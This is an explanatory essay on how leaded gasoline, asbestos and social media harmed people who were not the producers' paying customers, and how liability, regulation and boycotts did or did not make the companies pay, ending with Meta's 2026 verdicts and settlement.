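McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. National surveys had measured young children's blood lead only since 1976, so they estimated levels back to 1940 from the country's use of leaded gasoline, based on the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They then sorted people into seven bands by their blood lead in early childhood and multiplied the number in each band by the IQ loss that Lanphear and colleagues' results imply for it.

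The losses totaled 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 points a person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. Such losses are hard to see in any one person, since a child who scores 97 instead of 103 seems ordinary. But across the population, they pushed many people who were already struggling into the range of intellectual disability.

The total covers lead from every source, including paint and pipes, but it is often attributed to leaded gasoline, for example in *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*. Schwartz and colleagues attributed about half of the lead in Americans' blood in the 1970s to gasoline. Removing only that half would have saved fewer than half of the points, because the first few micrograms do the most harm.

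The published estimate of 824,097,690 lost IQ points is also less certain than it looks. McFarland and colleagues give margins of error for the number of people in each band but none for the IQ total. For 1940 to 1975, they assume that gasoline and blood lead were related in the same way as in later years. Some errors probably make the total too low, since it excludes everyone born before 1940 and blood tests miss lead that has built up in the bones. A loss of hundreds of millions of points from all sources of lead seems well supported, but gasoline's share is a rough guess.

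### What the producers paid

No court appears to have ordered a maker of tetraethyl lead to compensate the public for the lead in car exhaust. Ordinary exposure causes no distinctive disease like those that let asbestos workers sue, and nobody can tell whose gasoline the lead in a person's blood came from. The $305 million that three companies agreed to pay California cities and counties in 2019 was for lead paint. The phase-down took away the additive makers' American market, but refiners could pass on their extra costs, which Schwartz and colleagues expected drivers to bear in the long run.

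The penalties producers did face were for other things. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that Ethyl had broken antitrust law by using its patents to keep dealers from cutting prices, which harmed its own customers. The largest payments came 70 years later and concerned the additive's last markets. The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles from 1996. Shanghai began to phase it out in 1997, and China banned it nationwide in 2000. According to *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy*, the share of Shanghai's children with blood lead above 10 µg/dL fell from 57.8 percent in 1997 to 5.8 percent in 2006. Governments agreed on a worldwide phase-out at a summit in South Africa in 2002.

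Innospec, one of the last companies making tetraethyl lead, bribed officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. In Iraq it also paid to make a rival lead-free additive fail a test. It pleaded guilty in 2010 and paid British and American authorities $40.2 million. The next year it agreed to pay another $45 million to NewMarket, Ethyl's parent company, which made the rival additive. NewMarket could therefore collect damages for sales it had lost to lead, but the children who had breathed the lead could not. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021.

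### Ignorance or indifference

Until the 1970s, ignorance is enough to explain why drivers bought leaded gasoline. It was sold as Ethyl, a name that did not mention lead, and nearly every expert who spoke about it in public said it was safe.

After that, ignorance explains less of why people bought leaded gasoline. In mid-1985, after more than a decade of EPA restrictions on lead, leaded regular still made up about 38 percent of gasoline sales, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Most of it went into older cars that could legally use it. Some of their owners feared that unleaded fuel would wear out the engine's valves, although the US Army had switched many kinds of vehicle to unleaded in the 1970s and seen no increase in valve trouble. Misfuelers, who put leaded gasoline in cars that required unleaded, didn't have that excuse, since their cars carried a label telling them to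 use unleaded. Still, inspectors who detected misfueling couldn't tell what the owner knew about lead's effects on children.

About 84 percent of the inspected vehicles were correctly running on unleaded fuel, although it cost more and federal law did not require their owners to buy it. Some owners may have cared about air pollution. But misfueling was more common in older cars, whose warranties had run out, and in 1982 the rate was 15.1 percent in areas without regular emissions tests and 6.2 percent in areas with them. This suggests that many drivers bought unleaded to keep their warranty, to pass inspection or because the filler neck made leaded fuel awkward to pump.

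Drivers and their children breathed the air that drivers polluted, whereas the laundries in the detergent example lost nothing when the village's fish died. This made little difference to drivers' choices, because switching to unleaded would have cost one driver about $18 a year and kept the lead out of one car's exhaust among more than a hundred million. Schwartz and colleagues write that each user bore only an "infinitesimal fraction" of the damage that user caused. Cleaner air was worth far more to drivers than it cost, but no driver could get it by switching alone. A parent who was badly worried about lead could therefore misfuel and also write to Congress in favor of a ban without contradicting himself.

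For that reason Schwartz and colleagues expected little from public education. They also forecast that if the EPA left its rules alone and waited for older cars to wear out, leaded fuel would never fall below about 20 percent of all gasoline. The 1985 limit of 0.10 grams of lead per gallon did not depend on drivers caring about lead, because it made leaded regular more expensive to produce than unleaded. The EPA therefore expected leaded fuel's price advantage, which had tempted drivers, to shrink and possibly reverse.

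## Asbestos

Unlike leaded gasoline, which mostly harmed people who had no dealings with Ethyl, asbestos did its worst damage to people who handled it for a living. Asbestos is a group of heat-resistant minerals that split into fine fibers, and manufacturers put it in pipe insulation, brake linings, roofing and cement. Miners and factory workers were counterparties of the asbestos companies that employed them, so they could quit or hold out for better pay. The men who fitted insulation in shipyards and refineries were users, but the customers were the contractors and shipbuilders who employed them.

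Breathing asbestos dust can scar the lungs, a disease called asbestosis, and can cause lung cancer. It also causes mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that has almost no other known cause. *Asbestos Litigation*, a 2005 RAND report, cites an estimate that symptoms take about 40 years to appear. An insulator who started work at 20 could feel healthy until he was close to retirement, and quitting then would not remove the fibers from his lungs. Meanwhile, his employer had no complaint about the insulation, because it kept the pipes hot.

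### What the companies knew

Some of the industry's counterparties reacted early. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurance company Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. This protected the insurers, but the factories could still hire men who had no life insurance. Britain required asbestos factories to control their dust from 1931. According to *Global Asbestos Disaster*, the International Labour Organization first linked asbestos with cancer in a 1938 supplement to its encyclopedia of occupational health.

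In 1935 the trade magazine *Asbestos* wanted to print something about asbestosis. Sumner Simpson, president of Raybestos-Manhattan, which made brake linings, wrote to Vandiver Brown, the chief lawyer at Johns-Manville, "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." Brown agreed that the disease should get as little publicity as possible. Simpson kept the correspondence, and lawyers for sick workers obtained it in the late 1970s.

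Brown also arranged company funding for research at the Saranac Laboratory in upstate New York, under a 1936 contract that let the companies control publication. By 1943 its director, LeRoy Gardner, had found tumors in 81.8 percent of a group of mice that had breathed asbestos, according to Fletcher in *The Saranac Coverup*, a podcast episode made for a law firm that represents mesothelioma patients. The group was small, and Gardner wanted to repeat the test with better controls. He died in 1946, and the laboratory published its asbestos results in 1951 without the cancer findings, as the companies had insisted.

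A law firm that sues asbestos companies has an interest in making them look bad. But *The silence* (Lilienfeld, 1991), an article in a public health journal, also concluded that the industry and many of its insurers had systematically developed evidence that asbestos caused cancer and then suppressed it.

Simpson's letters are better evidence about asbestosis than about cancer, and about factory workers than about insulators. When the first lawsuits came, the companies argued that what they had known about their factories had no bearing on men who installed the finished product, so the workers' lawyers had to look for evidence that the companies knew insulators were falling ill too.

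### Selikoff's insulation workers

Latency could make a dangerous job look safe even to researchers. During the Second World War, the US Navy and the Maritime Commission examined workers at four shipyards and found only three cases of asbestosis among the pipe coverers. They concluded that covering pipes was safe if the dust stayed below a recommended limit. But *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* points out that most of the workers had done the job for less than five years, so the disease had not had time to develop.

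Irving Selikoff, a physician at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, avoided this problem by starting from old union records. With Jacob Churg and Cuyler Hammond, he listed 632 men who had joined the insulators' union in the New York area before 1943, and traced them to the end of 1962. The list included men who had since retired or become too ill to work, whom a workplace survey would have missed. Cancer of the lung or its lining had killed 45 of the men, compared with the 6.6 deaths expected among American men of the same ages. Cancers of the stomach and bowel had killed 29, about three times the expected number.

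They published these results in 1964, the same year Selikoff led a conference on asbestos at the New York Academy of Sciences. In a second study, his team took chest X-rays of 1,117 union members. About 10 percent of the men who had entered the trade less than ten years earlier showed signs of asbestosis, compared with more than 90 percent of those who had entered at least 40 years earlier.

Johns-Manville put its first warning labels on insulation in 1964, but sales did not fall. Government figures put American consumption at roughly 640,000 metric tons in 1960 and 670,000 in 1970, and it peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, according to *Asbestos*, an annual summary by the US Geological Survey (Flanagan, 2026). A few buyers may have switched to other materials, and sales might have grown faster without Selikoff's work. But buyers did not abandon asbestos in large numbers in the nine years after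 his first results. The contractors and builders who paid for it did not usually breathe the dust, and an insulator who learned of the danger in 1964 after twenty years on the job could not undo his exposure.

### Borel and the lawsuits

Clarence Borel worked as an insulator in Texas from 1936 to 1969. He testified that he had known the dust was bad for him but thought it dissolved in the lungs. He sued several insulation makers and died of mesothelioma before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld an award of about $79,000 to his widow. It held that a manufacturer must know what an expert in its field would know and must warn the people who use its product. It also held that Borel's estate could collect the full damages from any one of the makers whose asbestos had contributed to his illness.

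Before then, the law gave sick workers little. Workers' compensation paid limited sums and in return barred employees from suing their employers. Many state courts also held at first that the injury happened when workers first breathed the dust. Since workers had only a year or two from the injury to file a claim, their time ran out decades before they became ill. Legislatures later changed many of these rules so that the period began when workers learned, or should have learned, that they were injured.

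The economist Michelle White describes the asbestos cases as the largest body of personal injury litigation in American history, by number of plaintiffs, number of defendants and total cost. More than 20,000 people had sued by the early 1980s, and by the end of 2002 about 730,000 had filed claims against at least 8,400 companies and other organizations. RAND estimates that defendants and insurers had spent about $70 billion on the cases by then.

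| Where the money went | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants' and insurers' legal costs | 21 | 31% |
| Claimants' lawyers and expenses | 19 | 27% |
| Claimants | 30 | 42% |

The claimants' $30 billion averages about $41,000 each, but individual amounts varied widely. Law firms organized mass medical screenings at workplaces and filed claims in bulk, and companies often settled whole batches to save on trials. By the late 1990s more than 90 percent of new claims came from people who did not have cancer. Many had scarring on an X-ray but could still live and work normally. The scarring counted as a legal injury, and in some states they had to file soon after discovering it or lose the right to sue. Paying them left less money for people who would fall seriously ill later.

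### Manville's bankruptcy and the trusts

Manville (formerly Johns-Manville), the largest producer of asbestos products, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982. The bankruptcy judge wrote that the company filed because of the injury claims it expected in the future, "not a present inability to meet debts." The filing immediately halted the lawsuits against it.

The company emerged from bankruptcy six years later. Its plan set up a trust to pay victims, with assets valued at more than $3 billion, including 80 percent of the company's stock. In exchange, the court barred victims from suing the reorganized company, so they could claim only from the trust.

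The plan provided for 50,000 to 100,000 future claims. The trust began paying claims in full in 1988, and within two years it had paid out so much that a judge ordered it to stop all but the most urgent payments. It resumed in 1995 at 10 cents per dollar of a claim's agreed value. In 2001, after consultants forecast at least 1.5 million more claims, it cut the rate to 5 cents. Two men with the same cancer and the same agreed claim of $100,000 could have received $100,000 in 1989 and $5,000 in late 2001. The trust later cut payments to less seriously ill claimants even further so it could keep paying the sickest at the 2001 rate.

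Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew how many people would become ill. In the early 1980s, scientists' forecasts of asbestos cancers between 1985 and 2009 ranged from about 40,000 to about 229,000. The lowest came from a study done under contract with Johns-Manville. RAND checked the highest forecast against cancer registry data and found that its mesothelioma figures were between 10 percent too low and 20 percent too high.

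Manville became the model for other companies. By mid-2004 at least 73 asbestos defendants had dissolved or filed for bankruptcy, although asbestos was not always the only reason. The Government Accountability Office later counted 60 trusts, which had paid about $17.5 billion on 3.3 million claims by the end of 2010. One victim could claim from several trusts. Lloyd Dixon and two colleagues found in 2010 that the median trust paid 25 percent of a claim's agreed value, and the lowest paid 1.1 percent.

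Raymark, the successor to Simpson's company, tried another way to avoid its asbestos debts. In 1986 it created a new company, Raytech, which through a series of transactions acquired Raymark's only two profitable divisions and none of the debts. Courts ruled that Raytech had to pay anyway, but the companies fought over the extent of its liability until 1998. In 2002, 67 years after Simpson's letter, the trust for Raymark's victims was still not finished.

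### A bill that comes due in 35 years

The delay weakens deterrence even if the company eventually pays everything it owes. Suppose a factory can install dust extractors for $1 million. Without them, workers will fall ill and the company will owe $20 million in 35 years. If the company earns 7 percent a year on its money, a dollar due in 35 years costs it

1 / 1.07³⁵ ≈ 9.4 cents today,

so the whole bill costs $1.87 million today. The company should buy the extractors, but only because the harm is so large. If the bill were $10 million, it would cost $0.94 million today, and the company would save money by letting its workers fall ill.

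The $20 million bill deters the company only if the company expects to pay it in full.

| What the company expects | Cost of the bill today | Does it buy the extractors? |
|---|---|---|
| To pay all $20 million | $1.87 million | Yes |
| An even chance of paying nothing | $0.94 million | No |
| To pay 10 cents on the dollar through a trust | $0.19 million | No |

Executives in the 1930s had good reason to expect even less than the last row shows, because the law then gave workers so little.

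The manager who makes the decision may also leave before the bill arrives. Suppose he retires after ten years and sells his company shares. The $1 million he saved the company has grown to $1.97 million, and the bill is still 25 years away. If investors know about the bill, they will value it at $3.69 million, and his shares will be worth less than if he had bought the extractors. But if nobody outside the company knows that the dust is deadly, the share price includes the savings and not the bill. He then profits from keeping the research secret. The companies' control over what the Saranac Laboratory published had this effect, whatever their motives.

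These figures depend on the interest rate. A dollar due in 35 years costs 18 cents today at 5 percent and less than 4 cents at 10 percent. Damages also tend to rise with wages and medical costs. If they rise 3 percent a year, the cost at 7 percent goes up from 9.4 cents to about 26 cents.

A company can discount future damages and still compensate its victims. If it set aside $1.87 million and earned 7 percent on it, it would have the $20 million when its workers fell ill. The asbestos companies did not set aside enough, and by the time the claims came, many of them owed more than they had. A company that cannot pay for the harm it has done is judgment-proof, and the prospect of damages beyond its means does little to deter it.

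### The bans

Federal workplace limits on asbestos dust date from the early 1970s. The industry's trade association, founded in 1970 to counter bad publicity and regulation, claimed credit for much of the content of the 1972 limits. In 1989 the EPA issued a rule to phase out most uses of asbestos. The Fifth Circuit, which had decided *Borel*, threw out most of that rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The law then required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, and the court held that the EPA had not shown that its ban met this test. Many uses therefore remained legal, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge* (2025). In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement and gave the agency new authority to regulate chemicals that pose an unreasonable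 risk.

In March 2024 the EPA issued a rule banning the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still in significant commercial use. American industry used about 50 tons of asbestos fiber in 2025, all of it in plants that make chlorine and sodium hydroxide. Most of these plants must switch to other materials by 2029 and the rest by 2036.

The rule survived a change of government. In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider parts of the rule, but it dropped the plan the next month after an outcry, as Star Tribune's *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban* (2025) reports. On November 19, 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to the rule. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* explains that neither the industry groups, which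 thought the rule too strict, nor the unions and health groups, which thought it too weak, had proved that the rule had injured any of their members.

The rule therefore stands, but the court did not decide whether the EPA had the power to issue it. Two months earlier, another panel of the same court had struck down the agency's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, under the same law. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* suggests that this decision could disrupt EPA regulation of chemicals as much as the 1991 asbestos ruling did.

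### What the lawsuits achieved

This history could be read as a success for liability. The companies that hid the danger paid billions, and many went bankrupt. American consumption had fallen to about 32,000 tons by 1990, 96 percent below its peak, although the courts had let no general ban take effect. According to Flanagan, health concerns and liability caused the shift to other materials. The lawsuits also uncovered Simpson's letters, which no regulator had done. Chemical companies that remember Manville may now be more careful with new products.

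The lawsuits probably did speed the decline after 1973, though workplace dust limits and a ban on spraying asbestos insulation came in at about the same time, and nobody has cleanly separated the effects. But the lawsuits came too late to protect people who had already breathed the dust. RAND cites a forecast that about 89,000 more Americans would develop mesothelioma between 2005 and 2049. To prevent those cases, the threat of paying damages would have had to influence managers in the 1940s, 1950s and 1960s, and the record of those years shows little sign that it did.

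Much of the cost also fell on people who had no part in the decisions. Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues estimated that asbestos bankruptcies cost 52,000 to 60,000 jobs, and that workers with company retirement plans lost about a quarter of the plans' value on average. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies less involved with asbestos, in industries as far from insulation as food and textiles. RAND warns that executives who see little connection between their conduct and what they must pay have no reason to change that conduct. A careful company may conclude from Manville that it should avoid buying a business with an asbestos past.

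The pressure also did not extend beyond the United States. World consumption was about 930,000 tons in 2025, more than the United States used in its peak year, and Flanagan expects demand to continue for the foreseeable future, particularly for cement pipe and roofing sheets in Asia. Brazil's supreme court ruled asbestos mining unconstitutional in 2017 and upheld the ruling in 2023, but the country's only producer mined an estimated 150,000 tons in 2025.

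## Social media

An insulator could breathe asbestos dust for decades before he felt ill, but a teenager who feels worse after an evening on Instagram may notice it the same night. Delayed symptoms therefore do less to protect Instagram than they did to protect asbestos companies. However, she doesn't pay for Instagram, and quitting is harder if her friends stay.

### Who pays for Instagram

Meta, called Facebook until 2021, runs Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. Its customers are advertisers. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), advertising brought in $63.06 billion of its $64.60 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. An average of 3.64 billion people used its apps each day that September, and most of them paid nothing.

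Meta's advertising revenue depends on how many ads people see and what advertisers pay for each one. A company selling running shoes wants a teenager to notice its ad and buy the shoes. If she dislikes her body after an hour of scrolling, the ad is worth about as much as before, and if the app keeps her awake for another hour, Meta can show her more ads. Her unhappiness costs Meta money only if she spends less time on the app or if advertisers leave because of it. Although she uses the product, her position is closer to that of a third party than to that of a customer.

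### Why unhappy users stay

Users could still punish Meta by leaving in large numbers. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested whether people stay on social networks they would prefer did not exist in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024). In the summer of 2023 they ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, first about TikTok and then about Instagram.

The researchers first asked each student how much money they would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They used a standard method that gives people a reason to answer truthfully. A computer draws a price at random, and anyone whose stated minimum is at or below that price receives it and has to deactivate. Overstating the minimum can mean missing an offer worth taking, and understating it can mean deactivating for too little.

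The researchers then described a larger study. If they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, they would have all the participants there deactivate their accounts. They asked how much money each student would need to quit if the other participants had also been asked to quit for pay. Finally, they asked how much money each student would demand, or give up, to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own.

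| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted to quit if the other participants did too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would give up to have everyone quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users who would give up money to have everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows seem to contradict each other, but they fit together if a world without TikTok counts as zero. The averages then imply these values for a typical user:

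- Nobody uses TikTok: $0.
- Everyone uses TikTok, including her: −$24.
- Everyone uses TikTok except her: −$79.

Compared with a world where nobody uses the platform, the user is $24 worse off if she stays and $79 worse off if she quits alone. She therefore stays, even though she would gain $24 if everybody quit. For Instagram, the corresponding losses are $6 and $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Economists usually infer from people's use of a product that its existence makes them better off, but here that inference fails for many users even if they are perfectly rational.

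When the researchers asked students why they used an app they wished would vanish, the most common answer was fear of missing out. A later summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), also lists entertainment, information and addiction among the reasons students gave. When the researchers included the minority of students who didn't use TikTok, the average amount students would pay to have everyone quit rose from $24 to $43.

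Some students might have been expressing a general dislike of big technology companies or of people staring at their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which do much less to exclude non-users. If general dislike explained the results, students should have wanted everyone to give up maps too, but on average they wanted a large payment before they would agree to that.

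The dollar estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. Only 57 percent of the students who began the TikTok survey and 46 percent of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Women were overrepresented, and the participants were college students rather than young teenagers. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance that the large study would happen at about 45 percent. Those who thought it more likely had a stronger preference for everyone to quit, so participants' doubts probably led the experiment to understate the trap.

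Someone who joins a boycott also gives up more than they take from the company. In late 2026, Meta earned a little over $5 in advertising revenue per daily user every four weeks. Americans bring in several times the worldwide average, but even at $25, a student who quit Instagram on their own would lose more than Meta would. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company in this position can also keep its users by making life worse for people who leave, without improving the product. They give the example of Apple, whose iPhones show messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

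### Three scandals and a boycott

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' personal data through another developer's app. Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) puts the number affected at up to 87 million. Facebook's shares fell about 7 percent on the next trading day and nearly a fifth within ten days. Some users campaigned for people to delete their accounts. By the second week of May the shares had returned to their price before the reports.

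The shares fell again that July, by 19 percent in one day, after Facebook forecast slower growth and higher spending, some of it on security and privacy. Facebook had also lost about 3 million daily users in Europe, just after a strict European privacy law took effect. Part of the drop in the share price may have been a delayed effect of the scandal. The shares did not regain their price from before the drop until early 2020, but Facebook's revenue kept growing throughout.

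In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for deceiving users about their control over their data. It was the largest privacy penalty ever imposed on a company, and equaled about a month of Facebook's revenue. The company's shares rose almost 2 percent on the day the amount leaked, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

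In 2020, civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked Facebook's customers, the companies that advertise on it, to stop advertising there during July because it tolerated hate speech. More than 1,000 companies joined the boycott. When the consumer goods company Unilever announced on June 26 that it would stop advertising on Facebook in the United States for the rest of the year, Facebook's shares fell 8 percent. The shares recovered within two weeks, and Facebook's revenue in the third quarter was 22 percent higher than a year earlier.

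The boycott could affect only a small part of Facebook's revenue. Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, and the largest hundred supplied only 16 percent of its revenue. If all hundred had left for a month, Facebook would have lost about 1.3 percent of a year's revenue, and probably less, because it sells ads by auction and other bidders would have bought many of the vacated ad slots at a lower price. Many small shops also relied on Facebook to find customers while the pandemic kept people at home.

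In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing articles based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied before she left the company. In one presentation, Facebook's researchers wrote that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that this figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that girls with other troubles, such as loneliness, more often said Instagram helped.

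Facebook's shares fell about 5 percent on October 4, the day after Haugen identified herself on television, but all of the company's apps were down for six hours that same day. Facebook also paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

| Year | Revenue (billions) | Change | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $55.8 | +37% | Cambridge Analytica |
| 2019 | $70.7 | +27% | FTC penalty |
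| 2020 | $86.0 | +22% | Advertiser boycott |
| 2021 | $117.9 | +37% | Haugen's disclosures |
| 2022 | $116.6 | −1% | Apple's limits on tracking |
| 2023 | $134.9 | +16% | |

Meta's shares fell by about three-quarters between September 2021 and November 2022 and did not recover until January 2024. Little of this can be credited to Haugen. The biggest one-day fall, 26 percent in February 2022, came when Meta reported that it was losing users' time to TikTok and that a change by Apple would cost it about $10 billion that year. Apple had begun requiring apps to ask iPhone owners for permission to track them, and most people refused, so Meta could no longer aim ads as precisely or show advertisers as clearly which ads had led to sales. Meta's annual revenue fell only in 2022, after its product had become worse for the advertisers who pay for it.

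### What researchers know about teenagers

Researchers disagree about how much social media harms adolescents. American teenagers began to report more depression in the early 2010s, as smartphones and Instagram spread. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that social media caused much of the increase, especially among girls. Candice Odgers, another psychologist, replies that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, and that most of the studies Haidt relies on do not show which causes the other.

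Surveys tend to find that heavy users are somewhat less happy. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. Haidt and his collaborators object that this measure mixes social media with television and computers, and girls with boys. They find a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily, though it is still only a correlation.

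Experiments are better at showing cause and effect. Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks in 2018. Those who did reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Critics disputed his choice of studies and how he classified their results.

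Most of these trials lasted a few weeks and enrolled adults or college students. The participants knew they were giving up social media and could guess what the researchers expected. The TikTok experiment helps explain a deeper problem. A trial in which one person quits while her friends stay can't show what would happen if the whole class quit, and Haidt thinks social media does much of its damage by changing how whole groups of teenagers spend their time.

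Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to testing this. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so they compared the mental health of students at colleges that already had it with that of students at colleges that didn't yet. Depression and anxiety increased after Facebook arrived. But this early version of Facebook had no algorithm choosing what people saw, and the students were young adults.

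Official reviews have reached different conclusions. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in December 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population, though it recognized that some young people could be harmed. Earlier that year the US Surgeon General had warned that there was not enough evidence to call social media safe for children. Both statements can be true, because the committee was looking for proof of harm and the Surgeon General for proof of safety. Kehoe won the same disagreement about the burden of proof over leaded gasoline. An average effect near zero could also hide serious harm to a small minority.

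This uncertainty protects the companies from nearly everyone who might punish them. A girl who feels miserable can't easily tell whether Instagram, her exams or a quarrel is to blame. Advertisers who want to stay can cite the unsettled science, and investors can't predict what the courts will decide. A plaintiff has to show that an app contributed to her own illness, which is harder for depression, with its many possible causes, than for mesothelioma, which is usually caused by asbestos. The companies also know far more than outside researchers about what each teenager saw and for how long.

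### The verdicts of 2026

State governments have avoided part of the difficulty of proving harm by suing under consumer protection laws. These laws punish companies for misleading the public, so a state can win without proving that an app made any particular child ill. On March 24, 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about how safe its platforms were for children. By the autumn, the state had won a total of $942 million over child safety in two trials.

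The next day, a Los Angeles jury ruled on the harder question of causation. It found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman known in court as K.G.M., and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Snap, which owns Snapchat, and TikTok had settled with her before the trial. Meta takes in about $6 million in revenue every 16 minutes. But K.G.M.'s lawsuit was a test case, meant to help the two sides value thousands of similar claims. If 3,000 claims each ended in the same award, the companies would owe $18 billion.

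Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that Meta appealed in July, and News Radio 690 KTSM's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) reports that YouTube did too. No other young person's case had reached a verdict in Los Angeles by early November. Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled with the next plaintiff, who then dropped the claims against Meta. According to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026), the first school district chosen for a trial settled with all the companies. Two more teenagers were due to face Meta and Snap in the autumn. Meta settled with the second on October 30, after jury selection began, and Snap settled on November 2.

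The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) points out that settling early keeps executives off the witness stand and internal documents out of public view. Much of the benefit of the asbestos lawsuits came from making such documents public. Plaintiffs who settle get paid sooner, but other users learn less about the product.

### A settlement that depends on rivals

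The largest case began on August 18 in a federal court in Oakland, California. A coalition of states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hiding the risks and illegally collecting data about children under 13. Their investigation followed the *Wall Street Journal*'s 2021 articles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram* (2026). So Haugen's disclosures did cost Meta money, but through the law and five years later. Meta denied the accusations but settled on August 26, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify.

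California's attorney general put the maximum payment at $17 billion over ten years. Meta's figure of about $18.59 billion covers one more attorney general, and News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026) attributes the higher totals in news reports to a separate agreement with Texas. About $12.1 billion is guaranteed. If Meta pays that in ten equal yearly installments starting now, the payments are worth about $9.8 billion today at 5 percent interest.

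The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out what Meta has to change for users under 18:

- They can use the apps for two hours a day and not between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits.
- Notifications stop by default at night and during school hours.
- Meta hides the number of likes and removes filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
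- They can choose a feed that an algorithm has not personalized.

An independent auditor will check whether Meta complies, and a court order forbids the company from making misleading claims about its safety features. Teenagers could always choose to scroll less, but in court the states pressed Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, on how few of them had used an earlier feature that suggested taking a break. A default limit doesn't require each teenager to choose to stop while her friends continue.

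But the settlement applies only to Meta's apps. A teenager who reaches her limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and advertisers can follow her there. The careful detergent maker has the same problem when it loses customers to a rival that keeps selling the cheap drum. To address this, the settlement ties some of its terms to what competitors do. If other platforms accept similar rules, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. About $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar agreements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube, according to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026). If those companies refuse, Meta pays less, and its promise to keep the time limits lasts five years instead of ten.

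According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, told reporters that success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead". He has an interest in burdening Meta's competitors, but the TikTok experiment suggests that he is right.

### What the advertisers did

Meta (2026) reported a charge of $9.89 billion for the settlement in the third quarter, and its operating income fell 37 percent to $12.99 billion. Without the charge, operating income would have risen about 11 percent. Advertisers bought 10 percent more ads than a year earlier and paid 14 percent more for each one, and the number of daily users rose 3 percent. Most of the changes for teenagers were still to come, so these figures show only that the verdicts and months of bad publicity had not driven advertisers or users away.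 Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that the settlement was "hardly a body blow." In the third quarter Meta spent $34.91 billion on data centers and other capital projects, nearly twice what the states can collect from it over ten years.

Meta published those results on October 21, the same day that a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which had broken more than eight years earlier. A jury had found 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection laws, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000. Judge Francis Mathew calculated that the law justified a penalty of more than $219 billion but reduced it. Meta, which had asked him to cap the penalty at $3.45 billion, plans to appeal.

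Meta's shares rose about 4 percent in after-hours trading that evening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). An event study could not separate investors' response to the penalty from their response to the results, which beat Wall Street's expectations. The penalty equals about 1.25 percent of Meta's market value of nearly $2 trillion, and investors may doubt that it will be upheld on appeal.

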